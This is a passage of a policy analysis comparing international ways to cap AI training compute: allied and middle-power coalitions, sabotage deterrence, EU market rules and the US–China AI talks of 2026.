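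Supporters of the allied approach can reply that a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without being overtaken, and that the allies could offer China chips in return for joining. That offer may have little appeal now, because China has turned away most of the H200s it could have bought and so is unlikely to accept inspections to get more chips.

The allies' control over other countries would become more valuable if China later agreed to a limit for its own reasons. China would then have to restrain its own developers, and the allies would already be able to restrain most others.

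### Middle powers without either superpower

In 2025 the London AI company Conjecture proposed a coalition that could begin without the United States or China. Its members would accept a verification system like the one in the MIRI treaty, then press everyone else to join. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing AI services from them.

The penalties would grow as a non-member's AI research became more dangerous. Members would start with stronger export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo, and complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance which research triggers each step, and they would take each step together so that a superpower's retaliation would fall on all of them. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would give them a right to self-defence.

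The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so a country could sign early without having to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union and India together would barely pass both thresholds. Without India, the coalition would need other countries with a total of about 1.6 billion people, so India could nearly decide whether the agreement ever takes effect.

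The middle powers can restrain their own developers, but they can't force a limit on the superpowers, which already own enough chips. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea joined, the coalition could also cut off most of the supply of new advanced chips and chipmaking machines. But China makes some of its own AI chips, and the United States has advanced chip factories at home, so neither would run out completely. The coalition could therefore mainly make large training runs more expensive for the superpowers and hope they choose to stop.

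Economic pressure won't work if a superpower values winning more than anything the coalition can take away. Leaders who believed that superintelligence was two to five years away might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance. Conjecture included the right to self-defence in its plan partly for this reason. One of the plan's designers has also argued that severe economic measures could slow the superpowers while the middle powers prepared a military deterrent. A coalition may succeed with trade measures if it forms early, but if it forms late, it may have to threaten a war it would probably lose.

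The United States could also press members one at a time to leave, by threatening each with tariffs or the loss of military protection. The designer accepted that the first version of the plan didn't deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such penalties would help. Suppose the coalition has ten members, and each remaining member cuts trade with any country that leaves, causing it a loss of 1. Suppose also that the United States imposes a loss of 6 on every country that stays.

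| Members that leave together | Each leaver loses | Each would have lost by staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

No member wants to leave alone, but five members would gain by leaving together. The United States could also drive out one small country by imposing a loss of 10 on it. The next country to leave would then face penalties from eight trading partners instead of nine. Penalties therefore hold the coalition together only while members expect most of the others to stay.

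The designer also replies that some governments would be hard to tempt. If a government thinks that even the best outcome of an American victory would effectively end its independence, no trade deal will change its mind. Few governments seem to think this now. India, Japan, South Korea and Britain would be natural members of a middle-power coalition, but all four have joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative.

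The research organisation Forethought proposes a less confrontational plan for democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, and wants these countries to secure access to it. They would support the United States against China in return for AI services on the same terms as American customers. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

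Forethought treats a pause as a secondary demand to make if the United States is heading for total dominance. It thinks the United States might refuse, because it would give up a great deal by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI is low. Forethought also proposes "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise of access. Allies could in principle use the same switches to enforce a compute limit, though the United States would have to agree to the switches first.

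Carrying out the threat to supply China would make a compute limit harder to enforce, because China would get the machines and chips it can't yet make itself, and the allied chokepoints would lose much of their value. A threat to supply neither superpower would suit a compute limit better, but if the chipmaking countries carried it out, they would lose their two largest customers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

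A state that can't get a rival to sign an agreement might still be able to sabotage the rival's training runs. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

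Each superpower would watch for a project that might give the other permanent dominance. If it saw one, it could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or damaging a power supply. If those failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Since each side would expect the other to respond this way, neither would start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this already roughly describes the relationship between the superpowers.

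This threat has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no signatures, inspectors or trust. It lets a state stop one rival project at a time, and the rival can do the same. If both sides could always carry it out, the effect would resemble a limit on the most threatening projects. But neither side would know exactly where that limit was, and the threat would not stop training runs that both sides considered harmless.

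Whether sabotage deters anyone depends on the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a state values finishing a project at 100 and would lose 50 if a rival wrecked it. If p is the chance of sabotage succeeding, the project is worth

100(1 − p) − 50p

on average. This is below zero only if p is above two thirds. In the earlier example with two secret sites, U could disable only one and had to guess which, which gives a chance of one half. The state would therefore go ahead. These figures are invented, but a state that expects a larger prize will need a higher chance of failure to put it off.

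People who think detection is feasible point out that frontier projects employ thousands of people and use as much power as a city, which gives spies many ways to learn about them. But even a rival that knows where the data centres are has to recognise a dangerous run among ordinary ones, and the run may be short. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Outsiders might not see a decisive improvement in algorithms at all.

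The other dispute is about escalation. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that states will sabotage a technology they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous, and a government might ignore the threat of an attack if it doubted that its rival would take that risk.

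Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states reduce the danger by explaining in advance what would provoke them and by building large data centres away from cities. They also favour inspections that could show a project to be harmless. These changes are sensible, but each requires the rivals to cooperate, and together they start to resemble a treaty. The MIRI draft contains the same threat of sabotage, but its members would have agreed beforehand on a limit in FLOP. An agreed number would make one side less likely to attack a project the other thought was allowed.

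### One large market

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell or distribute general-purpose AI models in the European Union, regardless of where they are based or where they trained the model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report incidents.

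Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can't use the act to forbid a training run, because exceeding the threshold is legal.

A new European law could go further by barring from the EU market any model trained above a compute limit, or every product of a company that had exceeded the limit anywhere. The second version would be stronger, because a company couldn't avoid it by selling Europeans a smaller model. Either way, the EU can control only what is legally sold in its own market, so developers could still choose to train models above the limit.

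Suppose a company earns 20% of its revenue in Europe. If it trained above the limit and left the European market, it would have to increase its revenue elsewhere by a quarter to make up the loss. A company that expected a larger model to bring in that much would leave. Meta has already kept models out of Europe to avoid legal trouble. In 2024 it withheld some of its image-processing Llama models from European users and blamed unpredictable regulation.

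Many developers would rather comply, since a model has a single training history. A car company can build one version for Europe and another for elsewhere, but a developer would have to train a whole second model to meet a training limit just for European customers. Supporters of market rules can also reply that other countries may copy the rules. If Japan, Britain and India set the same condition, a developer would lose much more by staying out of those markets.

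Even if many markets set the same condition for sale, it wouldn't prevent danger from models whose developers don't depend on sales. The AI Act exempts models that developers use only for research before release, and it doesn't cover military or national security uses. A developer could train a very large model and use it internally to speed up research, and a government project could do the same without any European customers.

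Europe's most direct influence on training elsewhere comes from ASML in the Netherlands. Refusing to sell its chipmaking machines would affect both military and commercial projects, but only by limiting the supply of future chips.

### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China now discuss the risks of AI regularly, but they have not agreed to limit training compute. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced that they had agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round of talks in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

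Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

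Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). On the same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

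The most specific result was about military use of AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, and that competition between the countries would not affect this. Xiong reports Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Such a rule also wouldn't restrict the models either country trains.

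These talks match only the beginning of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. The path starts with joint declarations and the tracking of chips. The next steps are secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful AI systems and data centres, and advance notice of major training runs. States would then negotiate a ban and test the methods for verifying it.

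The incident channel belongs to the second of these stages, but that stage's reports and advance notice are missing. Either would help with a compute limit. For example, if each government promised to announce every run above 10^26 FLOP, the other could check the announcements against its own intelligence. If they proved accurate, both sides would have some reason to trust a later limit. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.

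### The five designs compared

| Design | What it can force | What it can only block | What it depends on most | Strongest objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty | A limit at registered sites; close to a universal limit if members will disable outsiders' clusters | Hidden runs that members find in time | Both governments fear superintelligence more than each other | Chips stay in place, so a superpower could quickly resume training | Monitoring preserves useful AI; shut-off switches could stop a member that leaves |
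| US allies without China | A limit on their own developers and in most countries that lack chips | Sales of advanced chips, machines and cloud access to China | China stays dependent on foreign technology for long enough | The allies would use their lead to race | A longer lead allows a longer slowdown |
| Middle powers | A limit on their own developers | Their own exports to the superpowers and imports of AI services | Economic losses outweigh the prize of winning | Washington can press members to leave | Joint retaliation and heavy penalties for defectors |
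| Sabotage deterrence | No general limit | A rival project that a state finds and can disable | Sabotage is likely to succeed, and the rival knows it | Detection may fail, and an attack could start a war | Clear warnings, remote data centres and inspections |
| EU market rules | Conditions on models that companies sell in Europe | Legal sale of models that break the rules | Developers need European customers | Internal, military and foreign projects escape | Other large markets can adopt the same conditions |
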